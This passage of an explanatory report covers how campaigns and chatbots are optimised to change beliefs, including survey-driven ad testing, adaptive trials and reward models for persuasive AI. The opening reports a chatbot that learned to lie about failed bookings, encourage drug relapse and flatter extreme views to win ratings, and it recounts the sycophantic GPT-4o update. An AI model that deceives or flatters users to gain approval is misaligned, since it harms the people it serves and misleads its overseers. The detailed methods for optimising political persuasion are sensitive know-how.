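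Within a few rounds, the chatbot had learned harmful ways of earning approval. It encouraged users who wanted to return to drugs. When a flight booking failed, it claimed success, because admitting the error brought bad ratings. When users asked about politics, it agreed with whatever view their question implied, however extreme. This last habit would defeat the purpose of an operator with a target belief, because the chatbot would tell opponents of the railway that they were right.

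In one version of the therapy setting, only 2 per cent of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and gave them such encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice. The descriptions included hints that these users were gullible, but the chatbot still treated them differently when the researchers removed the hints and left other differences. An average over all users would barely reflect this behaviour. The chatbot trained on this mix of users also scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

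Adding safety examples, which made up as much as three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting but improved scores on the standard tests. In the booking setting, using another model to remove harmful conversations before training stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings. However, the chatbot began talking users out of travelling instead, which is harder to recognise as a fault.

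The users were all simulated, and the researchers instructed them to reward bad answers in certain situations. The experiments are therefore good evidence of the effects of training on such ratings, but poor evidence of how often real users give them.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI used real users' ratings in developing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

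According to OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It also believed that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. Because OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, the episode does not show how much the ratings alone contributed.

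Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because its automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which had also been used to train the model, so it was poorly suited to revealing problems with those ratings. OpenAI later said that it would add tests for flattery and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the numbers look good.

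The blog post *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, as saying that including thumbs-up data at all is risky. OpenAI still considers the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Both positions can be right if developers use thumbs-down ratings to find faults without making thumbs-up ratings the goal.

### Delivery steered by surveys

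Some advertising systems have come closer to optimising a measured state of mind. In 2015 Facebook (now Meta) introduced a way to buy advertisements that aimed to get more people to remember them. *Brand Awareness* (Yan, 2015) says the system could not observe memory as it ran, so it used "real-time proxy metrics". For pictures, it compared how long someone looked at the advertisement with how long they usually spent on other posts. The advertiser then got an estimate of how many people would recall the advertisement within two days. Brandee's *Estimated ad recall lift (people)*, a copy of Facebook's definition, adds that the company calibrated this estimate with surveys and that it "may be imprecise".

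Viewing time thus guided delivery from moment to moment, and surveys corrected the estimate. But people can remember an advertisement without being persuaded by it. For example, a resident can remember an advertisement for the railway because it infuriated her.

Google went further with a YouTube bidding system that used survey answers directly. Google's *About Maximize Lift bidding* describes how the system asked people whether they would consider buying a brand, then used the answers to find others whom the advertisement might persuade to consider it. Survey results could improve while a substitute measure, the number of people who watched to the end, fell. Google warned advertisers to expect this fall, because the system was no longer optimising for views and an advertisement can work without being watched in full.

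This system is the closest commercial case to a belief feedback loop, but it only chose who saw the advertisement and did not change the content. Google withdrew it on 31 March 2022. Advertisers can still survey people, change the advertisement themselves and survey again, but this loop is slower. Google bars survey questions on sensitive topics, and its surveys covering advertisements beyond YouTube explicitly exclude politics and health.

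Advertisers still ask for "consideration", but the word can now refer to behaviour. *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025) describes training ad delivery on signals of consideration such as saves, comments and items added to a shopping basket. These signals arrive quickly and in large numbers, and collecting them does not require a survey.

### Why the measure and the goal separate

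Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law: a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people use it as a target. The argument has four premises when applied to persuasion.

1. The substitute has causes other than belief, such as curiosity or enjoyment of flattery.
2. Messages differ in how strongly they trigger those other causes.
3. The operator selects or trains messages on the substitute alone.
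4. The other causes are easier to increase than belief is, or increasing them gets in the way of persuasion.

If all four hold, much of the improvement in the score will come from something other than belief. How much this matters depends mostly on the fourth. Suppose a message's score is b + e, where b is its persuasive effect and e is everything else, and the standard deviation of e is three times that of b. If b and e are independent and normally distributed, a message that scores 10 points above average will on average be 10 × 1²/(1² + 3²) = 1 point more persuasive. Optimising the score then still makes messages more persuasive, but inefficiently. If the correlation between b and e is below −1/3, messages with higher scores are on average less persuasive. The teaser is an example, because it gets clicks by withholding the facts.

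Optimisation can also create the conflict, because a substitute that tracks belief well in messages written by people may fail on messages a machine has produced to score highly. AdLlama's reward model was accurate enough to raise click rates in the trial, but with further training, the texts it scored highest would have been repetitive or irrelevant. Rewarding belief change directly solves only part of the problem, since made-up statistics can change people's minds too.

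### When a substitute is good enough

Sometimes the easily observed action is itself the goal. *Viral Political Ads May Not Be As Persuasive As You Think*, an article republished by Swayable, which sells persuasion tests, accepts that engagement is a reasonable guide for advertisements seeking donations or volunteers, because the campaign can soon see whether money and sign-ups follow. It objects to using engagement to judge advertisements meant to persuade the undecided.

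A substitute can also be a better label than the outcome it stands for if that outcome is very rare. R-bloggers' *Forget Clicks* (2026), a summary of research on online advertising, reports that clicks predict purchases poorly, but models trained on visits to the seller's website often do better than models trained on purchases. If 10,000 people see an advertisement and 10 of them buy, chance alone makes that count uncertain by about 1/√10, or 32 per cent. If 500 visit the site, the uncertainty is about 4 per cent. Visits are then the better label, provided that the bias from using them in place of purchases is smaller than the noise they remove.

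An operator can find out whether clicks track belief only by measuring both. The city could pick 20 advertisements with a wide range of click rates, survey randomly assigned groups about each one, and see whether the most clicked are also the most persuasive. It would need to include its newest and highest-scoring advertisements and repeat the check after each major round of optimisation, because a result from last month's advertisements may not hold for this month's. Using a substitute that passed this check to choose the best of five human-written drafts carries little risk, but training a model against it for thousands of steps is much riskier.

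## Testing many messages and keeping the best

The simplest belief feedback loop, like the city's in the rail example, tests several messages on random samples and keeps the best. It needs no machine learning. Testing gains nothing if the messages are equally persuasive, or if staff could have picked the best one by reading them. Otherwise, the gain depends on how precisely the test measures the differences between messages.

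### How much real advertisements differ

The archive of 146 campaign experiments that Hewitt and colleagues analysed is the best evidence on this. All 617 advertisements were videos that promoted a Democrat or attacked a Republican. The control group watched a public service announcement on an unrelated subject, such as smoking. Respondents then rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to vote for the candidate, and the researchers rescaled the answers to 0–100. The archive includes every test that met the study's criteria, so the campaigns could not leave out unfavourable results.

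| Contest | People per advertisement | Average effect on vote choice | True spread between advertisements (SD) | Plausible range of the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 479 | 2.3 pp | 1.42 pp | 0.90 to 1.99 |
| 2020, below the presidency | 348 | 1.2 pp | 0.47 pp | 0 to 0.85 |
| 2020, presidential | 717 | 0.8 pp | 0.34 pp | 0.14 to 0.50 |

Measured effects vary more than true effects, because chance raises some results and lowers others. Researchers can calculate how much variation chance would produce with samples of a given size, and they attribute the rest to the advertisements. The table gives this remainder as the true spread. Across the archive, it averaged about half the size of the average effect, so advertisements were commonly 50 per cent more or less persuasive than average. For vote choice in 2020, the spread was nearer 0.4 times the average effect. In the races below the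 presidency, the data are compatible with no true differences between advertisements.

The ratio seems to depend on the kind of message. Tappin and Hewitt (2024), in *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response*, reanalysed ten studies of public health messages and found a median ratio of 0.27. Most of those messages were text only. In three studies of political videos, the median was 0.95, perhaps because videos can differ in pictures and sound as well as words.

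### What professionals can predict

A campaign would not need to test if its staff could recognise the best advertisement on sight. Hewitt and colleagues had research assistants rate each advertisement on features such as tone, messenger, emotional appeal and use of facts, then checked whether advertisements with a given feature did better. In 39 comparisons across contests, only one association was statistically significant and in the same direction every time. "Pushier" advertisements improved a candidate's favourability more in both 2020 contests, but this did not carry over to vote choice, and the assistants often disagreed about which advertisements were pushy.

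That standard is demanding, since a real but weak association would often fail to reach significance in at least one contest. But even together, the main features explained no more than a third of the variation in effects on vote choice within any contest, and in one contest they explained none. *What's at stake in political messaging?* (Hewitt, 2022) similarly found, in experiments that also covered policy issues, that none of the theories it tested reliably separated strong messages from weak ones.

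Professionals might still notice something that a list of features misses. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (2024), Broockman, Kalla and colleagues tested this with 172 messages about 21 issues, such as legalising marijuana and cancelling student debt. They took the messages from sources including advocacy groups' voter guides and politicians' social media accounts, and measured their effects in an experiment with 23,167 people. Then they asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict the results. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), 91 per cent of the practitioners said they were directly involved in developing messages.

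Practitioners and members of the public both did barely better than chance. The public overestimated the messages' effects, and once the researchers allowed for this, practitioners were not meaningfully more accurate. Neither long experience nor expertise in the issue helped. The measured effects were noisy because the experiment produced fewer than 400 answers per message. This noise would lower everyone's apparent accuracy and narrow any gap between the groups. The study is therefore stronger evidence that professional intuition is a poor guide than that it is worthless.

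Experts do better in studies of behavioural interventions. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, academics and practitioners predicted the effects of seven messages about masks more accurately than laypeople did, though all groups overestimated the effects. *Academics are more specific and practitioners more sensitive forecasting interventions* reports that practitioners were better than academics at predicting which interventions would do best, while academics were better at spotting the worst. If this holds for political messages too, practitioners may be more useful for shortlisting messages than for choosing the best one. Grow Progress' *How Well Do Political Practitioners Actually Persuade the Public?* cites Broockman and colleagues' survey, which also found that only 53 per cent of practitioners often used rigorous testing.

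Testing individual messages also differs from testing a theory. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* used a language model to write slightly different text for each respondent while keeping the same basic approach, so that the result would not depend on one researcher's choice of words. Averaging over many wordings hides the differences that an operator looking for the best message wants to exploit.

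### The gain from picking the winner

Suppose the true effects of k messages form a bell curve with an SD of t, and the test measures each effect with an error whose SD is s. The measured effects then have an SD of √(t² + s²). On average, the highest of k draws from a bell curve lies E(k) SDs above the mean, where E(k) is 0.56 for two draws, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. The winner's measured advantage over the average message is therefore E(k) × √(t² + s²).

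Part of that advantage is luck. On average, only a share t²/(t² + s²) of a measured advantage is real. Multiplying the two expressions gives

winner's expected true advantage = E(k) × t² / √(t² + s²).

The estimated t for the 2020 races below the presidency was 0.47 points. Individual answers to a yes-or-no question have an SD of about 50 points, so if a campaign in such a race tests ten messages on n people each, s is about 50/√n. Error in the control group's average can be ignored because it shifts every message's score equally and doesn't affect which one wins.

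| People per message | Error (s) | Winner's measured advantage | Winner's true advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.58 pp | 2.54 pp | 0.21 pp |
| 10,000 | 0.50 pp | 1.06 pp | 0.50 pp |
| No measurement error | 0 | 0.72 pp | 0.72 pp |

The average advertisement in those races had an effect of 1.2 points, so testing with 1,000 people per message would find a message about 17 per cent more persuasive than average, and testing with 10,000 would find one about 42 per cent more persuasive. These figures depend on t, the true spread, which is uncertain. If t were 0.85 points, the top of its plausible range, testing with 1,000 people per message would gain 0.62 points. If the messages were all equally good, testing would gain nothing.

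Testing more messages raises the chance that one is very good, but leaves fewer people to judge each. With the same spread and a total of 10,000 people, the expected gain is 0.15 points for two messages, 0.21 for five or ten, and 0.18 for twenty. A language model could write a hundred versions at almost no cost, but with only 100 people judging each one, the gain would drop to 0.11 points, less than from testing two. Choosing among large numbers of machine-written replies therefore requires a cheaper way to score them than surveying real people.

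Better measurement can increase the gain as much as a larger sample can. Suppose the campaign uses a 0–100 scale on which answers have an SD of 25, and adjusts for each person's earlier answer, which correlates with the later one at 0.8. The adjustment reduces the SD to 15 points. If messages differ by as much on this scale as before, 1,000 people per message give a gain of 0.51 points, about the same as 10,000 people answering yes or no once.

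### Why the winner looks better than it is

With 1,000 people per message, the winner in the example appears to beat the average message by 2.5 points but really beats it by 0.2. Its measured effect would be about 3.7 points and its true effect about 1.4, so a campaign that forecast votes from the test result would expect nearly three times as many as the advertisement would gain. This overestimate, often called the winner's curse, occurs even in a test run without mistakes, because picking the highest score favours messages whose scores were raised by chance.

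The cure is shrinkage, which moves each result towards the average according to how noisy it is:

corrected effect = average effect + t²/(t² + s²) × (measured effect − average effect).

In the example, the share t²/(t² + s²) is 0.08 with 1,000 people per message, so the corrected effect of the 3.7-point winner is 1.2 + 0.08 × 2.5 = 1.4 points. With 10,000 people per message, the share is 0.47.

When every message is tested on the same number of people, shrinkage changes the forecast but not the ranking. When the numbers differ, it can also change which message ranks first. A message that scored 5 points with 200 people has a corrected effect of about 1.2 points, because a sample that small gives almost no information about differences of this size. A message that scored 3.5 points with 5,000 people has a corrected effect of about 1.9 points, so it is the better choice despite its lower score.

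The correction requires an estimate of t, and five messages are too few to estimate it well. A campaign can estimate t from the spread in an archive of similar messages, or it can test the winner again on new people instead of correcting the first result. Luck in the first test does not affect the second, so the second result is right on average, provided that opinion has not changed in between.

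### How many people a test needs

Proving that one message beats another takes more people than choosing between them. Researchers usually accept a 5 per cent risk of declaring a difference where there is none, and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. The number of people needed per message is then

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / d²,

where d is the difference they want to detect. For a difference of 1 point on a scale with an SD of 25, this comes to about 9,800 people per message.

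A campaign that has to air an advertisement tonight does not need this much evidence. If it has already paid for all ten, running the one that tested best is on average better than choosing at random, however small the test. Stronger evidence matters when acting on the result is expensive, for example if the campaign would have to film a new series in the winner's style.

### What testing is worth

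A campaign that spends money on testing has less to spend on airtime. Hewitt and colleagues simulated a Senate campaign to examine this trade-off. They assumed that an advertisement costs $15,000 to make, that a survey respondent costs $2.50, and that without testing, $200 of advertising wins one net vote. For each budget, they ran 10,000 simulated experiments with each combination of advertisements and respondents, and found the combination that won the most votes.

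The best policy was to spend 10 to 13 per cent of the media budget on testing when the spread in the advertisements' effects was about half the average effect, and nothing when the advertisements were almost identical. Testing gained 1,581 votes for a campaign with $1 million and 15,197 for one with $5 million. Untested advertising would win about 5,000 and 25,000 votes at $200 a vote, so testing added roughly 32 per cent to the smaller campaign's total and 61 per cent to the larger one's.

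The richer campaign gains more because a given test costs the same however much airtime it improves. In the ten-message example with 1,000 people each, the test would cost $175,000 at Hewitt and colleagues' prices. A $1 million campaign would have 16 per cent less to spend on airtime than if it had made one advertisement and tested nothing, which would cancel out the winner's 17 per cent advantage. A $5 million campaign would lose only 3 per cent of its airtime and come out about 14 per cent ahead. The simulated campaigns did better than this partly because each used the best test size for its budget and partly because the simulation used a wider spread.

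Hewitt and colleagues conclude that experiments can increase the influence of money in elections. Four of the eight researchers had a financial interest in the testing company, Swayable, although the academics analysed the data independently. The vote totals depend on the assumption that differences between advertisements shrink outside the survey in the same proportion as the advertisements' average effect. The researchers knew of no test of that assumption.

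Tappin and Hewitt made a similar calculation for public health campaigns, using the costs from the vaccine advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Because the best message in a survey may not be the best in the field, they included a correlation between survey and field effects, with 0.5 as their best guess. For a typical campaign with a budget of $105,000, testing two messages on 900 people would increase the expected impact by 4 per cent, or about 1,200 more people influenced. The best design tested seven messages on 4,500 people and would increase the expected impact by 8 per cent.

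The larger test costs about $10,400, so the winner has to be 10 per cent more persuasive than an untested message to break even. Under Tappin and Hewitt's pessimistic assumptions, in which messages differ less and surveys predict field results poorly, the larger test reduces the campaign's impact by 8 per cent and the small test reduces it by 2 per cent. A typical campaign that had to pay a consultant $10,000 to run the test would also do better without it. Testing is much safer for campaigns with larger budgets. Tappin and Hewitt suggest that health agencies share their results so that small campaigns can benefit from tests they could not afford.

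### Adaptive trials

A fixed trial assigns the same number of people to every message throughout, even if one is clearly failing. An adaptive trial assigns more people to the messages that are doing well. Statisticians call this allocation problem a multi-armed bandit, after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines while paying for every pull. *Adaptive Experimental Design* (Offer-Westort, Coppock and Green, 2021) explains and tests a common solution called Thompson sampling.

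To see how one update works, suppose 300 residents each see one of three messages about a rail line, 100 per message. Afterwards, 50 of those who saw message A support the line, compared with 55 for B and 60 for C.

1. For each message, the software calculates how plausible every possible support rate is. If all rates were equally plausible at the start, the result is a Beta distribution whose two parameters are the number of supporters plus one and the number of opponents plus one: Beta(51, 51) for A, Beta(56, 46) for B and Beta(61, 41) for C.
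2. The software draws a random rate from each distribution, notes which message has the highest, and repeats this thousands of times. C comes out highest in about 73 per cent of the draws, B in 22 per cent and A in 5 per cent.
3. These percentages become the shares of the next batch. Of the next 300 residents, about 220 see C, 65 see B and 15 see A.
4. The software adds the new answers to the old ones and repeats the calculation. If 121 of the 220 support the line after C, 39 of the 65 after B and 8 of the 15 after A, then B and C both stand at 57 per cent overall. C's early lead has gone, and the third batch splits fairly evenly between them.

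Offer-Westort and colleagues compared this method with a fixed trial in simulations with nine messages and 1,000 people, who arrived in ten batches.

| True success rates | Fixed trial finds the best | Adaptive trial finds the best | Typical error about the best, fixed | Typical error about the best, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at 20%, eight at 10% | 90.9% | 96.8% | 3.1 pp | 2.1 pp |
| One at 20%, one at 18%, seven at 10% | 63.5% | 71.5% | 3.1 pp | 2.5 pp |
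| One at 11%, eight at 10% | 18.0% | 19.3% | 2.4 pp | 3.3 pp |

An adaptive trial works well when one message is far ahead. When the best message leads by only one point, an adaptive trial finds it hardly more often than a fixed trial does and measures its success rate less accurately. Campaign advertisements seem closer to the second case. Their true effects in 2020 typically differed by half a point or less, so an adaptive trial of ordinary size would mostly respond to random variation.

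The same contrast appeared when the researchers tried the method on 1,000 people recruited online, who said whether they would vote for ballot proposals. The software tested eight versions of a law against compulsory union membership and assigned 721 people to one that opened with a guarantee of "life, liberty, or property". About 93 per cent of them supported it. Ten proposals for raising the minimum wage produced no clear winner.

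Adaptive trials make effects harder to estimate, because the number of people who see a message depends on its earlier results. If a message does badly at first by chance, few more people see it and its average tends to stay too low, whereas the software keeps testing a message that does well by chance until its average evens out. Researchers can correct for this by weighting each answer by one divided by the probability that the person would get that message. An answer from someone who had a 5 per cent chance of getting their message then counts 20 times, so a few people can dominate the estimate. Even with this correction, in the simulations without a clear winner, ranges meant to contain the best message's true success rate 95 per cent of the time did so only 88 per cent of the time.

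The control group can also become too small to measure the persuasive effect, because software that treats "no message" as just another option will soon stop assigning people to it. Offer-Westort and colleagues designed a version that keeps the control group about as large as the leading message's group. They used it to test ways of getting partisans to answer factual questions about the economy correctly. Of 1,258 Republicans, 552 got the most successful treatment (a chance to win a gift card) and 493 were controls. The error around the 4.1-point effect was 1.7 points, compared with about 2.5 in simulations of a fixed trial.

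When an operator wants different messages for different people, a message that does poorly overall may still be the best one for a small group. *Contextual Bandits in a Survey Experiment on Charitable Giving* (Athey, Byambadalai and colleagues, 2022) used people's survey answers to decide which charity to show them. In simulations based on pilot data, standard adaptive methods dropped charities too quickly, and purely random assignment produced better targeting rules. Giving every charity a minimum share that declined slowly produced a final rule only about 1 per cent better than random assignment did. The clearer benefit was that participants saw more suitable charities during the trial.

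### Why results expire

A test measures how a message affects certain people at a certain time. The effect may change later if an opponent answers the argument or a news story makes the subject more or less important. In *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors early in the COVID-19 pandemic*, researchers found that a message based on reciprocity appeared to increase people's willingness to follow health advice. A repeat test about two weeks later, under nearly identical conditions, found no significant effect. The researchers could not tell whether the first result was a false positive or Americans' views had hardened in the meantime.

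If a campaign tests the same messages twice and nothing changes in between, the expected correlation between the two sets of results is t²/(t² + s²), the same share that determines shrinkage. In the example with 1,000 people per message, that is 0.08, so the second ranking would look almost unrelated to the first, and staff might mistake sampling noise for a change in voters. To detect real expiry, the campaign has to check whether the correlation is lower than noise alone would make it.

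The evidence suggests that rankings often last for months but not from one election to the next. Hewitt and colleagues reanalysed experiments in which researchers had tested policy advertisements twice, six months apart. The advertisements that did better the first time tended to do better again. Earlier research had also found that the effects of seven presidential campaign advertisements were similar at different points in the same election. But the advertising features that were associated with success in 2018 mostly failed to predict it in 2020. This may be partly because different candidates were running, with different strengths and weaknesses.

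If the messages' true effects now correlate at r with their true effects when tested, and the messages still differ by as much as before, the winner's expected advantage is r times what it was. With an r of 0.6, an advantage of 0.50 points falls to 0.30. A new test is worthwhile once the advantage it is likely to recover is worth more than the test costs, which happens sooner for a campaign with a large advertising budget.

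A shift in public opinion during an adaptive trial can also bias its results. Suppose messages A and C are equally good, but support for the railway falls from 55 per cent in the first week to 45 per cent in the second because of bad news. If A has 100 viewers in the first week and 15 in the second, its overall support is 53.7 per cent. If C has 100 in the first week and 220 in the second, its overall support is 48.1 per cent. C appears nearly 6 points worse only because the software showed it to more people after the bad news. Comparing messages within each week removes this error, as does weighting the answers by assignment probability, but neither correction gives a precise answer with only 15 viewers of A in the second week.

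## Training chatbots on recorded changes of opinion

A campaign that tests finished advertisements has to survey people again for every new one. A chatbot writes each reply during the conversation, so nobody can test it in advance. In experiments published in *Science* in 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues instead trained models on conversations whose effects on opinion they had already measured, then used those models in new conversations.

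### Three experiments in sequence

The experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025 and used 19 language models. The smallest had half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the largest were leading commercial systems of the time. A computer randomly assigned each participant a political stance, a chatbot to argue for it, and one of eight instructions to the chatbot on how to argue. Most control participants chatted with an AI about something non-political, such as dogs or office work. The total of 76,977 participants counts some of the 42,357 individuals more than once.

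The first experiment supplied the training data. In the second, the researchers compared trained and untrained versions of two Llama models, which anyone can download and modify. They also tested the reward model on three OpenAI models. The third experiment tested only commercial models. The researchers did not retrain any models on the conversations from the second experiment, so the results cover a single round of feedback.

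### Scoring replies before sending them

The reward model was a version of GPT-4o. To train it, the researchers cut each of the 56,283 recorded conversations at every turn, so that a seven-turn conversation gave seven examples of increasing length. The model learned to predict from each fragment how persuasive the whole conversation would be. It also learned to predict the person's next reply, whether the person had given the latest message a thumbs-up, and how they rated the conversation for enjoyment, learning, quality of argument and empathy. The researchers were interested only in the predictions of persuasion, but the extra tasks helped prevent the model from memorising chance patterns in the training data.

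For example, a resident might tell the city's chatbot that the new rail line costs too much. The chatbot drafts several replies, such as one comparing the budget with that of a similar line elsewhere and another describing the cost of traffic jams. The reward model predicts the effect of each draft given the conversation so far, and the software sends the draft with the highest predicted effect.

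This method can credit the wrong reply. Every fragment of a conversation is labelled with the final outcome, so if the second reply annoyed the resident and the fifth won her back, both get the same label. The model can still learn, because good replies should appear more often in successful conversations, but it needs many conversations.

### Copying successful conversations

For fine-tuning, the researchers selected conversations that were more persuasive than expected, because choosing those with the largest changes of opinion would have favoured easy issues and easily persuaded people. They first removed conversations with the weaker chatbots, then predicted each remaining participant's final answer from their earlier answer, the issue, their demographics and other characteristics. They kept the quarter of conversations in which the final answer most exceeded the prediction. This left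 10,302 conversations, of which they used 9,270 for training and the rest for checking.

Luck probably accounted for much of this apparent success. The study's margins of error imply that people's final answers still had a standard deviation (SD) of about 15 points after adjustment for their earlier answers. If the conversations' true effects had an SD of 3 points, a figure invented for illustration, the top quarter of conversations would beat their predictions by about 19 points on average, but only 0.8 of those points would come from better persuasion. A model that copied them perfectly would be less than a point more persuasive than one that copied conversations at random.

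The reward model learned from equally noisy labels, but it had six times as many conversations, including the failures.

### What each method gained

The table gives persuasive effects in percentage points.

| Chatbot | No persuasion training | Fine-tuned | Reward model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Second experiment** | | | | |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 5.9 | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Llama, 405 billion parameters | 7.6 | 7.8 | 9.8 | 9.9 |
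| GPT-3.5 | 8.4 | | 8.1 | |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 8.6 | | 8.4 | |
| GPT-4.5 | 11.4 | | 11.5 | |
| **Third experiment** | | | | |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 8.6 | | 8.9 | |
| Grok-3 | 9.1 | | 9.7 | |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 | | 11.8 | |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 11.8 | | 12.7 | |

On the two Llama models, the reward model added 2.32 points on average, about a third of the original effect. Fine-tuning added 0.26 points, with a plausible range of −0.17 to 0.69, so the experiment rules out a large benefit. Using both was no better than using the reward model alone. Slightly more people dropped out of some groups than others, but the reward model's gain was still 2.22 points when the researchers assumed that everyone who left had kept their earlier opinion.

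The smaller Llama became 51 per cent more persuasive, making it about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg says this shows that very small models "can be fine-tuned" to match huge commercial ones. However, fine-tuning the chatbot, in the narrow sense used here, failed. The successful system also used a version of GPT-4o as a reward model to score a dozen drafts at every turn, so it was not small as a whole. Someone with only a laptop could run the small Llama but not this reward model. A smaller reward model might also work, but the experiments did not test one.

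The researchers also estimated how much persuasiveness depends on a model's size, measured by the computation used in its original training. Among open models with the same later training for ordinary conversation, a tenfold increase in computation was associated with an extra 1.83 points. At that rate, the reward model's 2.32 points were equivalent to about an 18-fold increase in computation.

### Why commercial models gained less

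The reward model helped commercial chatbots much less. It changed their effect by −0.08 points in the second experiment, where it chose among 12 drafts, and by +0.80 in the third, where it chose among 20. The weighted average was a gain of 0.63 points on an effect of 9.8. Chance could explain the difference between the two results. The extra drafts should have made little difference, because the best of 20 draws from a bell curve averages 1.87 SDs above the mean, compared with 1.63 for the best of 12, which raises the expected gain by only 15 per cent.

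As with testing advertisements, choosing among drafts helps more when their effects differ more. If the true effects of 12 drafts have an SD of 1 point and the reward model's scores correlate with them at 0.5, the highest-scoring draft is on average 1.63 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.8 points better than a random one. If the SD is only 0.2 points, the gain is 0.16 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models' drafts resemble each other more because developers have trained these models heavily to answer consistently.

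The results for individual models count against another possible explanation, that the reward model scored commercial chatbots' replies less accurately. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o supplied much of the training data, so the reward model should have scored its replies especially accurately, yet that chatbot's effect changed by only −0.1 and +0.3 points. The largest gains among commercial models, 1.0 and 1.3 points, were for the March 2025 GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which had supplied none of the data.

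All the drafts at a given turn followed the same instruction. Drafts that followed different instructions, such as telling a story or listing facts, would probably have varied more. The researchers therefore think their results are probably a lower bound on what a reward model can add.

The training a developer gives a model can affect its persuasiveness more than a reward model does. In the third experiment, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the researchers believe the two were of similar size. OpenAI has not published enough about its training for outsiders to tell what caused the difference.

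### A study in which fine-tuning worked

Fine-tuning did better in a smaller study from October 2026, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues). In the study, 835 Americans gave their opinions on ten issues, such as whether to keep the penny or enlarge the Supreme Court, before and after reading a short text on each.

Some participants read texts by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at one of three stages of training. At the first, it had been trained only on conspiracy websites. At the second, the researchers had also fine-tuned it on arguments from a persuasion study by the AI company Anthropic. At the third, they had added preference optimisation, which used pairs of arguments to make the model more likely to produce the one followed by a larger rise in agreement and less likely to produce the other. The remaining participants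 read texts by GPT-4 or a single sentence stating the position.

| Text | Average change in opinion (scale points) |
|---|---|
| One sentence | 0.056 |
| Llama trained on conspiracy websites | 0.103 |
| The same, then fine-tuned on arguments | 0.178 |
| The same, then preference-optimised | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Fine-tuning raised the change by 0.30 SD. Preference optimisation added only 0.03 SD, but with about 175 people in each group, the true figure could be from about −0.18 to +0.24 SD. As Dalmiere and colleagues point out, the study therefore does not show that preference optimisation is useless. They also note that they drew the preference pairs from the data they had already used for fine-tuning, which may have left little more to learn.

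The two studies of fine-tuning used different starting points. In the British experiments, Llama could already hold an ordinary conversation and follow an instruction to persuade before fine-tuning. The American study used as its baseline a model that had just been trained to write like a conspiracy website. Fine-tuning on arguments may only have restored that model's ability to write a competent argument. A comparison with the original Llama would have tested this, but the study did not include one.

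The training data also suited the American task better. The fine-tuned model learned from claims paired with arguments, then had to write arguments for claims. The model in the British experiments had to learn from whole conversations how to reply to anything a stranger typed.

The American fine-tuning does not appear to have used feedback, since Dalmiere and colleagues describe no selection of arguments by their measured effect until preference optimisation. The improvement therefore came from learning to write arguments in general, and the stage that used recorded changes of opinion added nothing detectable. In the British experiments, fine-tuning on conversations chosen for their effect on opinion also produced no clear gain. The studies conflict over whether imitation can make a model more persuasive, but feedback did not clearly improve what the model learned by imitation in either.

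The effect sizes are also closer than they look. Dalmiere and colleagues averaged each person's change over ten issues before calculating the SD. Averaging removes random variation, which shrinks the SD, so the same change of opinion equals more SDs. If a person's changes on different issues were unrelated, the effect on a single issue would be 0.30/√10, or about 0.1 SD. The British result for fine-tuning, 0.26 points, is about 0.02 SD on a single issue, and the reward model's 2.32 points are about 0.15 SD.

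The result for GPT-4 is a reason for caution. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found that texts by GPT-4 clearly changed Americans' opinions, yet here they did no better than a single control sentence. Each control sentence stated the position that the longer texts argued for ("The penny should stay in circulation"), so some control participants may also have moved towards that position.

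### Facts as the active ingredient

Hackenburg and colleagues also examined what the more persuasive chatbots did differently. An instruction to present facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The next-best instruction beat the basic one by 1.4 points. Two techniques from research on human persuasion did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which connects a position to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the listener's views.

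The researchers used GPT-4o to count the checkable claims in each conversation. Instructions that produced more claims also tended to change opinions more, by about 0.30 points per additional claim. The correlation was 0.77, though it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.99. In a separate analysis, the number of claims explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect across all experimental conditions, and 75 per cent among commercial models.

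These figures do not prove that each added fact changes minds. The researchers randomised the instructions rather than the number of facts, and telling a chatbot to use evidence may also change its tone, the length of its replies and how expert it sounds. The reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation on the Llama models. At 0.30 points per claim, this would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained, so the reward model probably also favoured more relevant claims or other qualities of a reply.

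### The loss of accuracy

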